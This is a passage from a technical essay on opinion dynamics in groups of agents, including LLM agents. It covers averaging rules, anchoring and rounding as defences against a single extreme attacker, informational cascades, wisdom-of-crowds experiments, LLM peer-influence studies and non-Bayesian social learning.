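The attacker can also choose its opinion after the designer has chosen the anchoring. At a φ of 0.16, moving the attacker's opinion from 3σ to 10σ raises the error from 0.056σ² to 0.28σ², and at 20σ the honest agents would do as well by ignoring each other. Anchoring limits the attacker's share of the final opinion, but even a small share can cause a large error if the attacker's opinion is extreme enough. A bounded scale, such as a probability between zero and one, limits that error.

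These figures describe opinions that have stopped changing, and short discussions can end differently. In the group of 100, open agents that stop after three rounds have an error of 0.017σ². Their error stays below 0.056σ² for seven rounds, so a large group can protect itself better by stopping early than by anchoring. In a small group, the error grows too quickly for this to work. Three open agents facing the same attacker have an error of 3.1σ² after three rounds, three times what each would have had alone.

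### Rounding opinions

Agents can also resist an attacker without remembering their first opinions, by ignoring small pulls from their neighbours. Granular DeGroot dynamics, a rule that Amir and colleagues designed to withstand agents that deviate from it, works this way. Opinions must be multiples of 1/m, or hundredths if m is 100. In each round, an agent rounds each neighbour's opinion to the nearest allowed value, averages the rounded opinions, and rounds the result. If two allowed values are equally near, the agent takes the one closer to its current opinion.

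Consider a long row of agents that all hold 0.6, with an attacker at one end that always holds 0. Each agent averages its two neighbours and rounds to the nearest tenth, breaking ties toward its current opinion. In round 1, the attacker's neighbour moves to 0.3. In round 2, the next agent's average is 0.45, so it moves to 0.5. The agent after that then has an average of 0.55, so it stays at 0.6, and nothing changes from then on. The attacker has shifted only two agents, while under ordinary averaging it would eventually have pulled the whole row to 0.

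If the agents round to hundredths instead, the attacker shifts ten of them. A larger m gives a finer grid, which lets agents average away more of their errors but also lets a false opinion spread further. At the coarsest setting, where m is one, opinions are either 0 or 1 and each agent adopts the majority view among its neighbours.

Amir and colleagues prove that for any desired accuracy and probability, there is an m for which every agent far enough from all the attackers ends up that close to the truth with at least that probability. "Far enough" is a fixed number of links that doesn't depend on the size of the network. The guarantee holds even if the attackers change their opinions in any way within a bounded range. The rule also removes any misreading smaller than half a grid step. The same guarantee holds for a variant without rounding, in which an agent keeps its opinion from two rounds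 earlier if the new average is within a small distance ε of it, and otherwise moves to a point ε short of the average.

Like Golub and Jackson's result, the guarantee requires first opinions that are independent and right on average. It also requires that no agent have more than a fixed number of neighbours, and that the number of agents within r links of any agent grow fairly slowly with r. A flat grid meets these conditions, but branching trees don't, and neither do small-world networks, in which a few links connect any two agents. The guarantee doesn't help a small, fully connected group of LLM agents, because everyone is one link from the attacker.

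Rounding can still help a fully connected group if it is large. Suppose 100 honest agents and one attacker each hold a probability, and each honest agent averages all 101 of them and rounds to the nearest 0.02. After one round, the honest agents all agree. From then on, the attacker can shift their average by at most 1/101, which is less than half a step, so their opinions never change again. But the steps must be large enough. With steps of 0.01, an attacker at 1 would pull the honest agents from 0.3 to 0.5, one step per round. With only three honest agents, the attacker can shift the average by up to a quarter, so the steps would have to be larger than 0.5, which would leave hardly any opinions to choose from.

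### Herding among honest agents

The agents discussed so far could read each other's exact opinions. If agents see only each other's choices, a group can reach the wrong conclusion even when every member is honest and reasons perfectly. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, discovered this independently.

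In the simplest version, agents choose one after another between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each agent has a private signal that points to the right option 70% of the time, independently of the other signals. Agents can see earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Agent 1 follows its signal, so agent 2 can tell what that signal was. Agent 2 makes the same choice if its signal agrees, and otherwise tosses a coin because the two signals cancel out.

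Suppose both have chosen A. If A is right, this happens with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If B is right, it happens with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. Agent 3 should therefore believe in A with probability 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or 75%, based on the two choices alone. A private signal for B would lower this to 57%, which still favours A, so agent 3 chooses A whatever its signal. Agent 4 can work this out, so it learns nothing from agent 3's choice and is in the same position. All later agents choose A too, and their choices reveal nothing about their signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

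If the first two agents choose differently, their choices cancel and agent 3 starts afresh. Each pair of agents starts a correct cascade with probability 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.195, and otherwise leaves the next pair to start again. A wrong cascade therefore eventually forms with probability 0.195/0.79, or about 25%. The group is right about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than a single agent. A majority vote over 101 of the private signals would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

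Each agent in a cascade makes the best choice it can, but its choice gives later agents no new evidence. An agent that acted on its own signal would be right 70% of the time instead of about 75%, but everyone after it could learn from that signal. If the first twenty agents all did this, the twenty-first could combine their signals with its own and be right 97% of the time. Banerjee, like Bikhchandani and colleagues, concludes that the group would do better if some members relied more on their own information than is rational for them individually.

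A thousand agents in a cascade provide no more evidence than the two that started it. Cascades are therefore fragile, and Bikhchandani and colleagues use them to explain why fashions change abruptly. In the example, an agent whose signal is right 80% of the time would go against the crowd if its signal did, and later agents would take notice if they knew how accurate that signal was. People in laboratory versions of the game also follow their own signals more often than the theory predicts, and long cascades often break as a result. But there is evidence that people defer in this way outside the laboratory. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of kidney transplants in which patients refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

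Herding is a weaker argument for anchoring than capture is. If agents could see each other's signals, a run of contrary signals would eventually overturn any wrong choice, even if every agent were completely open to persuasion. Agents therefore have to disclose their first opinions, but they don't have to hold on to them. Many LLM discussions, including those of Batra and colleagues, ensure this disclosure by having all agents answer before any of them reads another's answer. The danger of herding is greatest when agents speak in turn and pass on only their conclusions.

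### Social influence in human estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people learn each other's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve. Each student made five successive estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. After each round, the students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for two others, and neither for the remaining two. The researchers paid for every estimate close to the truth, so nobody gained by conforming.

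Many of the students' guesses had the wrong order of magnitude. The plain average of their first estimates of Switzerland's population density, for example, was 2,644 people per square kilometre, but the true figure was 184. The researchers therefore compared logarithms, which amounts to using the geometric mean, and this was 132 for population density.

When students saw the others' estimates, the group's estimates became much less diverse, but the error of their average hardly changed. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates. Lorenz and colleagues scored its position from six, if it lay between the two middle estimates, down to zero, if it lay outside the range, and social influence lowered the score by about one point. Yet the students grew more confident. Someone who consulted such a group would get twelve fairly similar answers from fairly confident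 people, and might not suspect that the truth lay near the edge of the range or beyond it.

The average did improve slightly in the groups that saw it, probably by accident. The students saw the arithmetic mean of the estimates, which was usually far too high. The geometric mean was usually a little too low, so the feedback pulled estimates up towards the truth.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that the students' individual estimates became more accurate after the exchange, and Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed. When a group loses diversity while the error of its average stays the same, its mean individual error must fall. The reply maintains that an outside decision-maker can still be misled. Opinions tend to stay diverse even after people have influenced each other, so the decision-maker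 may assume that the truth lies in between, when it often lies near the edge of the range.

The experiment therefore supports holding on to first opinions mainly because this helps whoever consults the group. A developer who wants to know how much to trust a group of agents should keep their first answers, since their final answers will look more certain than they are. If each agent has to act on its own opinion, the same results favour listening to the others.

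Later work suggests that the result depends on where a group starts. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that when members of a group share a bias, learning each other's estimates makes them cluster more tightly around the wrong value. It proposes using the people who resist this influence to get a better estimate. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the findings of an earlier experiment in a simple model. It argues that whether social influence helps or harms depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy, so the question has no general answer. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four sets of experimental data on 2,885 people. They found that neither network structure nor the distribution of first estimates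 is enough on its own to predict the effect of social influence, because each changes the effect of the other.

### What anchoring costs honest agents

The main objection to anchoring everyone equally is that it makes honest groups less accurate. If no attacker is present and all agents have equal influence, the expected squared error of each agent's final opinion is

σ²[φ² + (1 − φ²)/n]

With 100 agents and a φ of 0.16, the error is 0.035σ², about 3.5 times that of fully open agents. However many agents join, the error cannot fall below φ²σ², which is 0.026σ² here, so a level of anchoring that suits a hundred agents loses most of the benefit of having a million. The agents also never fully agree, and Abedini and colleagues warn that strong anchoring makes it hard for a network to reach a joint decision. They recommend instead changing how much agents trust each other during the discussion.

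The loss is smaller when agents share errors, since discussion would not remove those anyway. If every pair of agents has errors with a correlation of 0.5, 100 open agents reach an error of 0.505σ², and agents with a φ of 0.16 reach 0.518σ², which is less than 3% worse. Anchoring therefore protects a group of similar models with little loss of accuracy, though mostly because such a group had little to gain from discussion.

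Holding on to a first opinion reduces accuracy more in a varied group, where some agents are much more accurate than others. With a φ of 0.16, an agent that starts 3σ from the truth ends up about half a σ away, even if the rest of a large group has settled on the right answer. An agent that starts close to the truth loses almost no accuracy by holding on.

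## The case for making persuadability match accuracy

When all agents are equally anchored to their first opinions, the inaccurate ones correct themselves too little, and when all are equally open, the worst opinions dilute the best. Both problems shrink if agents that are more likely to be wrong are also more persuadable. Tian and colleagues work out the ideal settings for a DeGroot network in which first opinions are independent and right on average, but some agents are more accurate than others.

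### The best influence weights

The expected squared error of the consensus is p₁²σ₁² + … + pₙ²σₙ². Suppose we take a small amount of influence ε from agent j and give it to agent i. The error changes by about 2ε(pᵢσᵢ² − pⱼσⱼ²). Unless the bracket is zero, a small transfer in one direction or the other lowers the error, so at the minimum pᵢσᵢ² must be the same for every agent. The best influence weights are therefore proportional to precision, 1/σᵢ², and the error they give is

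1/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₙ²)

Even a poor agent keeps some influence, because its errors are independent of the others' and partly cancel them.

To turn influence weights into susceptibilities, we return to the equation pⱼ = p₁w₁ⱼ + … + pₙwₙⱼ. Let sᵢ be agent i's susceptibility and qᵢⱼ the share of it that goes to agent j. Then wᵢⱼ = sᵢqᵢⱼ for two different agents, and wⱼⱼ = 1 − sⱼ. If we substitute these and subtract pⱼ(1 − sⱼ) from both sides, we get

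pⱼsⱼ = p₁s₁q₁ⱼ + … + pₙsₙqₙⱼ

where qⱼⱼ is zero. This is the equation for influence weights again, with pⱼsⱼ in place of pⱼ, for a network in which agents give weight only to others. Its solution is proportional to the agent's centrality cⱼ, which depends on who reads whom and not on how stubborn anyone is. This is why influence pⱼ is proportional to centrality divided by susceptibility, cⱼ/sⱼ. To make it proportional to 1/σⱼ², each agent's susceptibility must be proportional to cⱼσⱼ², its centrality times its error variance.

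### Three agents of unequal accuracy

If three equally central agents have first opinions with variances of 1, 4 and 4, the plain average has an error of (1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1.00, no better than agent 1 alone. The table shows how the group does with other susceptibilities.

| Ratio of susceptibilities | Influence weights | Error of the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 |
| 1 : 2 : 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 |
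| 1 : 4 : 4 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.67 |
| 1 : 16 : 16 | 8/9, 1/18, 1/18 | 0.81 |
| 4 : 1 : 1 | 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 1.59 |
| 4 : 1 : 4 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1.92 |

Matching susceptibility to variance cuts the error by a third, and reversing the match raises it by more than half. As in the star, only the ratio of the susceptibilities affects the consensus, and raising them all in proportion makes the group reach it sooner. With susceptibilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and each agent dividing its attention equally between the other two, the error of the group's average is already 0.72 after one round.

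Tian and colleagues prove that giving more accurate agents more influence beats the plain average as long as no agent's advantage in influence exceeds its advantage in precision. Beyond that limit, whether it beats the plain average depends on the group. If three agents have variances of 1, 2 and 2, the plain average has an error of 0.56, and the best persuadability ratio, 1:2:2, lowers it to 0.50. Any ratio more extreme than 1:4:4 does worse than the plain average because the group relies too heavily on one agent. Giving less accurate agents more influence always does worse than the plain average.

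A designer must also know which agent is most accurate. The last row of the table shows the error when the designer mistakes agent 2 for the most accurate. At a ratio of 1:4:4, a wrong guess raises the error by 0.92, while a right guess lowers it by only 0.33, so the designer must be right at least 73% of the time to reduce the error on average. At the milder ratio of 1:2:2, being right 56% of the time is enough. Uncertainty about which agent is most accurate is therefore a reason to keep the differences in susceptibility small.

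A designer who knows the variances could also skip the discussion and take a weighted average of the agents' initial opinions, which gives the same 0.67. Matched susceptibilities are more useful when nobody collects the opinions, or when each agent has to act on its own.

Accuracy alone also doesn't determine how much influence each agent should have when agents share errors. Suppose two of three equally accurate agents are copies of one model that always make the same mistake. Matching gives each agent a third of the influence, and the group's error is 0.56σ². Treating the two copies as one agent, with half of the influence between them, lowers the error to 0.50σ².

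### Why matching can fail in unequal networks

The rule depends on centrality as well as variance, so an agent that many others read may need to be very susceptible even if it is accurate. For example, suppose a star network has a hub and nine other agents, and the variance of the first opinion is 1 for the hub and 4 for each of the others. If susceptibility is proportional to variance alone, the hub is a quarter as susceptible as the rest and has 4/5 of the influence. The error of the consensus is then 0.66, compared with 0.37 for a plain average and 0.36 if all the agents in the star are equally susceptible.

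The hub has a centrality of 1/2 and each of the others has 1/18, so the best susceptibility for the hub is (1/2 × 1)/(1/18 × 4) = 2.25 times theirs, even though it is by far the most accurate agent. This gives the hub 31% of the influence and reduces the error to 0.31. Tian and colleagues prove that susceptibilities in exact proportion to variance are ideal only if all agents are equally central.

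If agents' susceptibilities are fixed, a designer can instead change who reads whom. Tian and colleagues suggest that a moderator estimate each participant's susceptibility from its successive answers and use the estimates to decide how many links each should have. When links run both ways and agents divide their attention to others equally, an agent's centrality is proportional to its number of links. The ideal number of links is proportional to the agent's susceptibility divided by its variance, so an accurate agent that is easily persuaded should have many links.

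Leaving out the least accurate agents is cruder than ideal weighting but can work nearly as well. In a group of four with variances of 2, 3, 20 and 24, the plain average has an error of 3.06. Averaging only the best two reduces the error to 1.25, close to the 1.08 from ideal weights on all four.

### Agents that are wrong on average

The rule changes if agents have systematic biases, as LLMs often do. In *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026) look for the levels of anchoring that minimise the squared bias of the group's average final opinion under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. If every agent tends to overestimate, the least biased agent should have all the influence. Anchoring only that agent achieves this, provided every other agent listens to it directly or indirectly. A designer who knows that all the agents tend to overestimate can identify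 the least biased one without knowing the truth, because its estimates are the lowest on average.

If some agents overestimate and others underestimate, the group can eliminate its bias. For example, biases of +2 and −1 cancel out when the agents' influence weights are 1/3 and 2/3. An agent with large errors can therefore deserve influence because its errors run in the opposite direction to everyone else's.

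Minimising bias alone can be a poor goal. Suppose one agent has a bias of 1.0, another 99 have a bias of 1.1, and every first opinion has a variance of 1. Giving the least biased agent all the influence gives an expected squared error of 1² + 1 = 2, whereas the plain average gives about 1.22. The paper defends minimising bias on the ground that a small variance around a biased value still gives poor results, but here the plain average removes nearly all of the variance and adds only about 0.1 to the bias.

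The paper's result on anchoring is useful whatever the goal. If every agent can reach every other through a chain of readers, suitable anchoring can produce any set of positive influence weights, even when all the agents are very open. For example, if the three agents with ideal weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 each divide their attention equally between the other two, anchoring of 1 for agent 1 and 1/3 for the others produces these weights. Anchoring of about 0.064 and 0.016, respectively, produces the same weights.

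If an attacker joins and each honest agent gives it the same weight as every other agent, the attacker's influence on the honest agents' average final opinion is 19% with the strong anchoring and 91% with the weak one. The agents' anchoring should therefore differ according to their relative accuracy, and its overall strength should depend on the risk of an attack.

### Do more accurate people revise less?

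These settings require a designer who knows how accurate each agent is. The case for matching would be stronger if less accurate agents yielded more without a designer's help, as less accurate people sometimes do. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates and revise them after a moderator shares the group's answers. Tian and colleagues cite Delphi experiments in which participants who kept their estimates were more accurate than those who changed them, and even than the group as a whole.

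Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, used data from existing experiments to estimate how much weight people give to others' estimates. People's revised estimates fitted a weighted geometric mean of their own estimate and those they saw, which is the averaging rule applied to logarithms. Someone who first says 100, sees 400 and weights the two equally would move to 200. The weights varied from person to person, so the researchers could identify the people who resisted influence. Tian and colleagues report that relying on these people greatly improved the group's accuracy.

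Becker, Brackbill and Centola reported in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017) that social influence made groups' average estimates more accurate, even as individual estimates grew more similar. According to Tian and colleagues, accuracy improved because the more accurate participants resisted influence more.

In two experiments, clinicians exchanged their judgements in egalitarian networks, in which nobody is more central than anyone else. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, the clinicians whose diagnostic assessments were less accurate made larger revisions (P < 0.001). *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* reports a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.66 between accuracy and resistance to revision. Both papers credit this pattern for the improvement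 in the clinicians' judgements.

However, the size of a revision is an imperfect measure of susceptibility. Suppose the truth and the group's average are both 100, and two people who start at 110 and 140 each move halfway to the average. The less accurate person moves by 20 and the more accurate one by 5, though both have a susceptibility of one half. Error and revision size can therefore correlate even when everyone is equally susceptible.

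An improvement in the group's average is better evidence. In an egalitarian network of equally susceptible people, everyone has the same influence, so averaging leaves the group's average unchanged. If the average moves closer to the truth, as Becker and colleagues found, the people nearer the truth have probably given less weight to others. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, however, the error of the average hardly changed.

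### Do more accurate LLMs revise less?

Researchers have measured which LLMs yield to which, but have barely compared this with which ones are right. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified statements as positive or negative, answered common-sense questions with yes or no, and judged whether remarks were sarcastic. Each model first labelled every text ten times and explained its choices. When two models disagreed, the researchers showed one the other's label and explanation next to its own and had it choose again. They scored how much more likely it became to choose the other's label, from 0 for no change to 1 for always switching.

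Most scores were above 0.5, so the models usually gave way to a single dissenter. The score depended more on the listening model than on the speaking one. Across models and tasks, average scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 between listeners and 0.10 between speakers. This fits the idea that each agent has its own susceptibility. However, in about 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, the listener became more attached to its original label, which the averaging rule can't account for.

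Laustsen and colleagues found that the more certain models were, the more susceptible they tended to be to persuasion (a rank correlation of 0.61). They measured certainty as the share of texts to which a model gave the same label all ten times. On sarcasm, Google's Gemma 27B was certain on 98% of the texts and had a susceptibility of 0.89, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was certain on only 42% and had a susceptibility of 0.28.

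Certainty is a poor guide to accuracy, so this may not be the reverse of good matching. Gemma 27B gave about 92% of the remarks a single label every time, although the true labels were split almost evenly between two. It can't have been right much more than 60% of the time, so it had good reason to yield. The result therefore leaves open whether the less accurate models were more persuadable, but it does show that a developer can't use consistency to decide which agents should be stubborn.

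Larger models were not consistently more influential either. When Laustsen and colleagues paired a small and a large model from the same family, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as influential as the large ones. Alibaba's Qwen was the only family in which the small model had little effect on the large one. Yet small models improved more after hearing from large ones than large models did after hearing from small ones, which suggests that the large models were more accurate.

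Changes in performance provide a more direct but rough test. When two agents disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. If both yield equally often, their gains and losses cancel, so the pair improves on average only if the wrong agent yields more often. Hearing from another model improved performance on the sarcasm task, where the models had most to gain, but generally reduced it on sentiment, the easy task, apparently because models with the right answer yielded too often.

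Developers can influence how readily a model yields. Qwen 72B scored only 0.13 when it heard from Llama 70B about sarcasm, but 0.76 when the researchers stopped showing Qwen its own earlier answer. Llama 70B's score stayed at 0.53 after the same change, so the effect of such a change on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. All these models were compressed versions of fairly old releases, and each exchange lasted a single round.

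### Do specialists lead, and are they right?

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of general-purpose models with groups made up mostly of specialists. Each group had 48 agents, which judged 20 statements about what medicines treat, half of them true. The agents answered alone and then revised their answers ten times, each time after reading how many of their neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure. In the general-purpose groups, every agent was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the specialist groups, 42 of the 48 agents were versions of Llama 3 that developers had trained further for fields such as clinical medicine, chemistry or finance.

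In the groups with specialists, the share of agents holding the most common answer rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on average. In groups of identical models with different role descriptions, it rose only from 0.93 to 0.97. The first version of the paper, based on half as many runs, reported that specialists more than doubled the shift in consensus. But much of the difference may come from the starting points, since identical models almost agree before they communicate and have little room to move. The groups with specialists also ended further from full agreement.

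Savcisens and colleagues also measured each agent's influence by how far its neighbours moved in the direction it had just moved, compared with chance. Some agents in the specialist groups consistently led more than others, but these differences accounted for only 5.75% of the variation in influence when the specialists had random role descriptions and 2.95% when the descriptions matched their training. In groups of identical models, the figure was 0.81%.

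The paper does not test whether the leaders were the accurate agents, and the models' first answers make this hard to assume. The clinical model was right on 70% of the statements, the same as the general-purpose model, and a biomedical one was right on 55%. The best scores came from a model trained for multilingual dialogue (85%) and one trained for cybersecurity (80%). Two models trained for coding and mathematics judged every statement to be correct. With only 20 statements, the gap between 55% and 70% is three answers, and the researchers had chosen the statements partly to produce disagreement with the clinical model. Medical training was thus no sign of greater accuracy here. Telling agents which role matched their training also had no detectable effect on the change in consensus.

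The agents Savcisens and colleagues studied moved more when they were less confident, unlike those of Laustsen and colleagues. But the two studies measured different things. Savcisens and colleagues took confidence from the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer, and recorded how far its probabilities moved, whatever its neighbours believed. Their agents' confidence also overstated their accuracy. In the groups with specialists and matching roles, average confidence was 72%, but only 60% of the agents' first answers were right.

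Neither study gives developers reason to expect that a group of LLMs will match persuadability to accuracy on its own. Developers would have to create that match, for example by training agents to yield only to good reasons or by giving them scores that show how much to trust each other. These scores need to be based on how agents perform on questions with known answers, because consistency, size and specialist training were all unreliable guides to accuracy.

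## The case for fresh evidence

So far, each agent has brought a single opinion to the discussion, and the group could at best combine those opinions well. But agents that can run tests, search documents or observe events keep learning while they talk. Their persuadability may then need less careful tuning, because they can use new evidence to correct mistakes made in exchanging opinions. That would help developers, who often don't know which of their agents are accurate.

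### Averaging with new signals

Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, add evidence to the averaging rule. In every round, each agent receives a private signal, such as a test result, and uses probability theory to update its own opinion. It then averages the result with the opinions its neighbours held in the previous round:

xᵢ(k+1) = wᵢᵢ x̂ᵢ(k+1) + the sum of wᵢⱼxⱼ(k) over the other agents j

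Here x̂ᵢ(k+1) is agent i's opinion after updating on the new signal but before any averaging. The rule is non-Bayesian because an agent doesn't try to infer the evidence behind its neighbours' opinions. If the signals stop, the rule reduces to the DeGroot rule, and nothing corrects drift caused by the agents' own bias.

Suppose a patient has a disease, and two agents are trying to find out whether they do. Both agents start with a probability of 0.5 that the patient has it, and each gives half its weight to the other's belief. In every round, agent 1 sees a new test result, which is positive 80% of the time if the patient has the disease and 20% of the time otherwise. Agent 2's signals are uninformative. The table shows two rounds in which both tests are positive.

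| | Start | Round 1, after the signal | Round 1, after averaging | Round 2, after the signal | Round 2, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.691 |
| Agent 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.575 |

Each positive test multiplies agent 1's odds by 0.8/0.2, or four. The first test raises its belief from 0.5 to 0.8, and averaging with agent 2's 0.5 brings it back down to 0.65. Agent 2 learns of this change only in round 2, when it averages its own 0.5 with agent 1's 0.65. Agent 1 would have reached 0.941 by then on its own, so listening to an uninformed agent slowed it down. With enough tests, however, both agents become certain of the truth.

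To see why, take the logarithm of each agent's probability for the truth and add these up, weighted by the agents' influence weights. Averaging never lowers this sum, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. New signals raise the sum on average. It cannot exceed zero, so it must level off. This can happen only when new signals no longer change agent 1's belief, which means agent 1 is certain of the truth. Agent 2 must then be certain too, or averaging would make agent 1 less certain.

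Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that all agents learn the truth, with probability one, under four conditions. Every agent's opinion must be able to reach every other agent, directly or through a chain of readers. Every agent must give some weight to its own updated opinion. At least one agent must initially give the truth a probability above zero. For each false answer, at least one agent's signals must fit the truth better. The proof also assumes that agents know how likely each signal is under each possible answer.

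The last of the four conditions applies to the group's combined evidence, so no single agent needs enough evidence to find the truth. In one of the paper's examples, seven agents in a ring face eight possible answers, and each agent's signals can rule out only one, a different false answer for each agent. An agent working alone would be left with seven candidates, but the group finds the right one. The condition fails in the earlier example of two fair coins because each coin looks the same whether or not the two match.

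Unlike Golub and Jackson's result, this theorem doesn't require a growing network or a limit on any agent's influence. If signals keep arriving, a group of two can learn the truth, and so can a group whose most influential agents have the least informative signals.

### How openness affects the speed of learning

Influence still determines how long learning takes. The learning time is easiest to calculate for a variant in which agents take a weighted geometric mean of probabilities and rescale the results to add up to one. *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2015) shows that these log-linear rules follow if agents' only departure from full rationality is to treat their neighbours' current opinions as a summary of everything those neighbours know.

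With two possible answers, the log-linear rule amounts to averaging log-odds, the logarithms of x/(1 − x). A new signal adds to an agent's log-odds, and averaging spreads the addition around the network. In the long run, every agent's log-odds for the truth therefore grow in each round by an average of

p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

where pᵢ is agent i's influence weight and dᵢ is the average amount its signals add. For the medical test, dᵢ is 0.8 × ln 4 − 0.2 × ln 4, or 0.83. If the only agent with informative signals has half of the influence, the group needs about 11 rounds to get from 0.5 to 0.99. If that agent has a tenth of the influence, the group needs about 55. Over the three rounds that Batra and colleagues mostly used, even the faster group would typically reach only 0.78.

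In the same sum, an agent that mistakes positive results for negative ones has a dᵢ of −0.83. If the hub of a star network has half of the influence and reads its tests backwards, it cancels the evidence of all the other agents, however many there are. If the sum is negative, every agent becomes certain of the false answer, and more evidence only speeds this up. The risk is serious for copies of one LLM, because they are likely to misread the same document in the same way. Fresh evidence removes a shared error in the agents' first opinions but not one in how they interpret evidence.

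Models of social learning commonly assume that each agent reads its evidence correctly, as *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) points out. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Imperfect Private Signal Structure* (2019) drops this assumption and sorts agents by how they misread their signals. Conservative agents do the most to help the network learn the truth, while those it classes as radical or negative can prevent learning. The paper recommends that agents avoid overconfidence.

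### Truth seekers and those they leave behind

Agents may also refuse to listen to anyone who disagrees with them too much. In bounded-confidence models, an agent averages only the opinions within a fixed distance ε of its own. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, add a pull from the truth:

xᵢ(k+1) = αᵢT + (1 − αᵢ) × (the average of all opinions within ε of xᵢ(k))

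Here T is the truth and αᵢ is the strength of its pull on agent i. An agent with αᵢ above zero is a truth seeker. The rule resembles the Friedkin–Johnsen update, with the truth in place of the agent's initial opinion. The pull represents whatever evidence the agent gathers, but the model doesn't specify where that evidence comes from.

If all agents are truth seekers, they all converge on the truth, however weakly they are drawn to it. *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (Kurz and Rambau, 2014) proves the harder result that every truth seeker converges on the truth even if other agents are not drawn to it at all. The full theorem, as stated in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018), adds that each of those other agents either converges on the truth or stops, after finitely many rounds, at an opinion at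 least ε away from it.

For example, suppose ε is 0.2 and the truth is 0.5. One truth seeker with a pull of 0.3 starts at 0.4, and five agents with no pull start at 0.6. In round 1, the five move to the average of all six opinions, 0.567, and the truth seeker moves to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.567 = 0.547. After that, the five agents' distance from the truth shrinks by 5% per round (the pull divided by the number of agents, 0.3 / 6), so a single truth seeker leads all six to 0.5. But a seventh agent with no pull that starts at 0.9 stays there forever, because no other agent is ever within 0.2 of it.

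Adding truth seekers can cause more agents to miss the truth. Proskurnikov and Tempo report simulations in which a few agents fixed at the truth brought everyone to it, while a larger number did not. A small example shows how this can happen. With the same ε and truth, suppose agent A starts at 0.65 and agent B at 0.84, so that B can hear A but not the agents at the truth. If one agent sits at 0.5, A stays near B long enough to bring B within range of the truth, and both reach it. If ten agents sit at 0.5, they pull A to 0.541 in the first round, while B moves only to 0.745. The gap between A and B is then slightly more than 0.2, so B hears nobody and stays at 0.745.

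There is no general limit on how long this takes. Kurz and Rambau describe a truth seeker that gets very close to the truth and then moves away again. Suppose the truth is 0.5, the truth seeker starts at 0.7 with a pull of 0.3, and another agent, which has no pull toward the truth, starts at 0.31. After nine rounds, the truth seeker has reached 0.508, and the other agent is within its range for the first time. In the next round, the truth seeker falls to 0.436. Both agents reach the truth in the end, but stopping the discussion after round 10 would leave the truth seeker further from it than at any time since round 3.

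### When agents choose what to test

In both models, evidence arrives regardless of what the agents believe. But researchers usually test the ideas they find promising, so a group that gives up on a good idea also stops collecting the evidence that could change its mind. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this danger in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

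In his example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they know. Their probabilities that the new one is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two test it. The new treatment is better, but by chance each test gives a result that is 1.5 times as likely if it is worse. When all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so they never find out that it is better. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen only to 0.56, and she would have continued testing.

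Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten such researchers, with 10,000 runs for each network. Groups in a ring, where each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but took much longer. When he tried every possible network of three to six researchers, those with fewer links tended to be more reliable. The difference was modest, since all the six-researcher networks succeeded in 80% to 90% of runs. When only one researcher was still testing the new treatment, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to stop testing it in the next round.

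Stubbornness can have the same effect as sparse links. In a second paper, from 2010, Zollman gave the researchers more extreme initial beliefs, which take more evidence to shift. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports that this also kept rival options under test for longer and helped the group.

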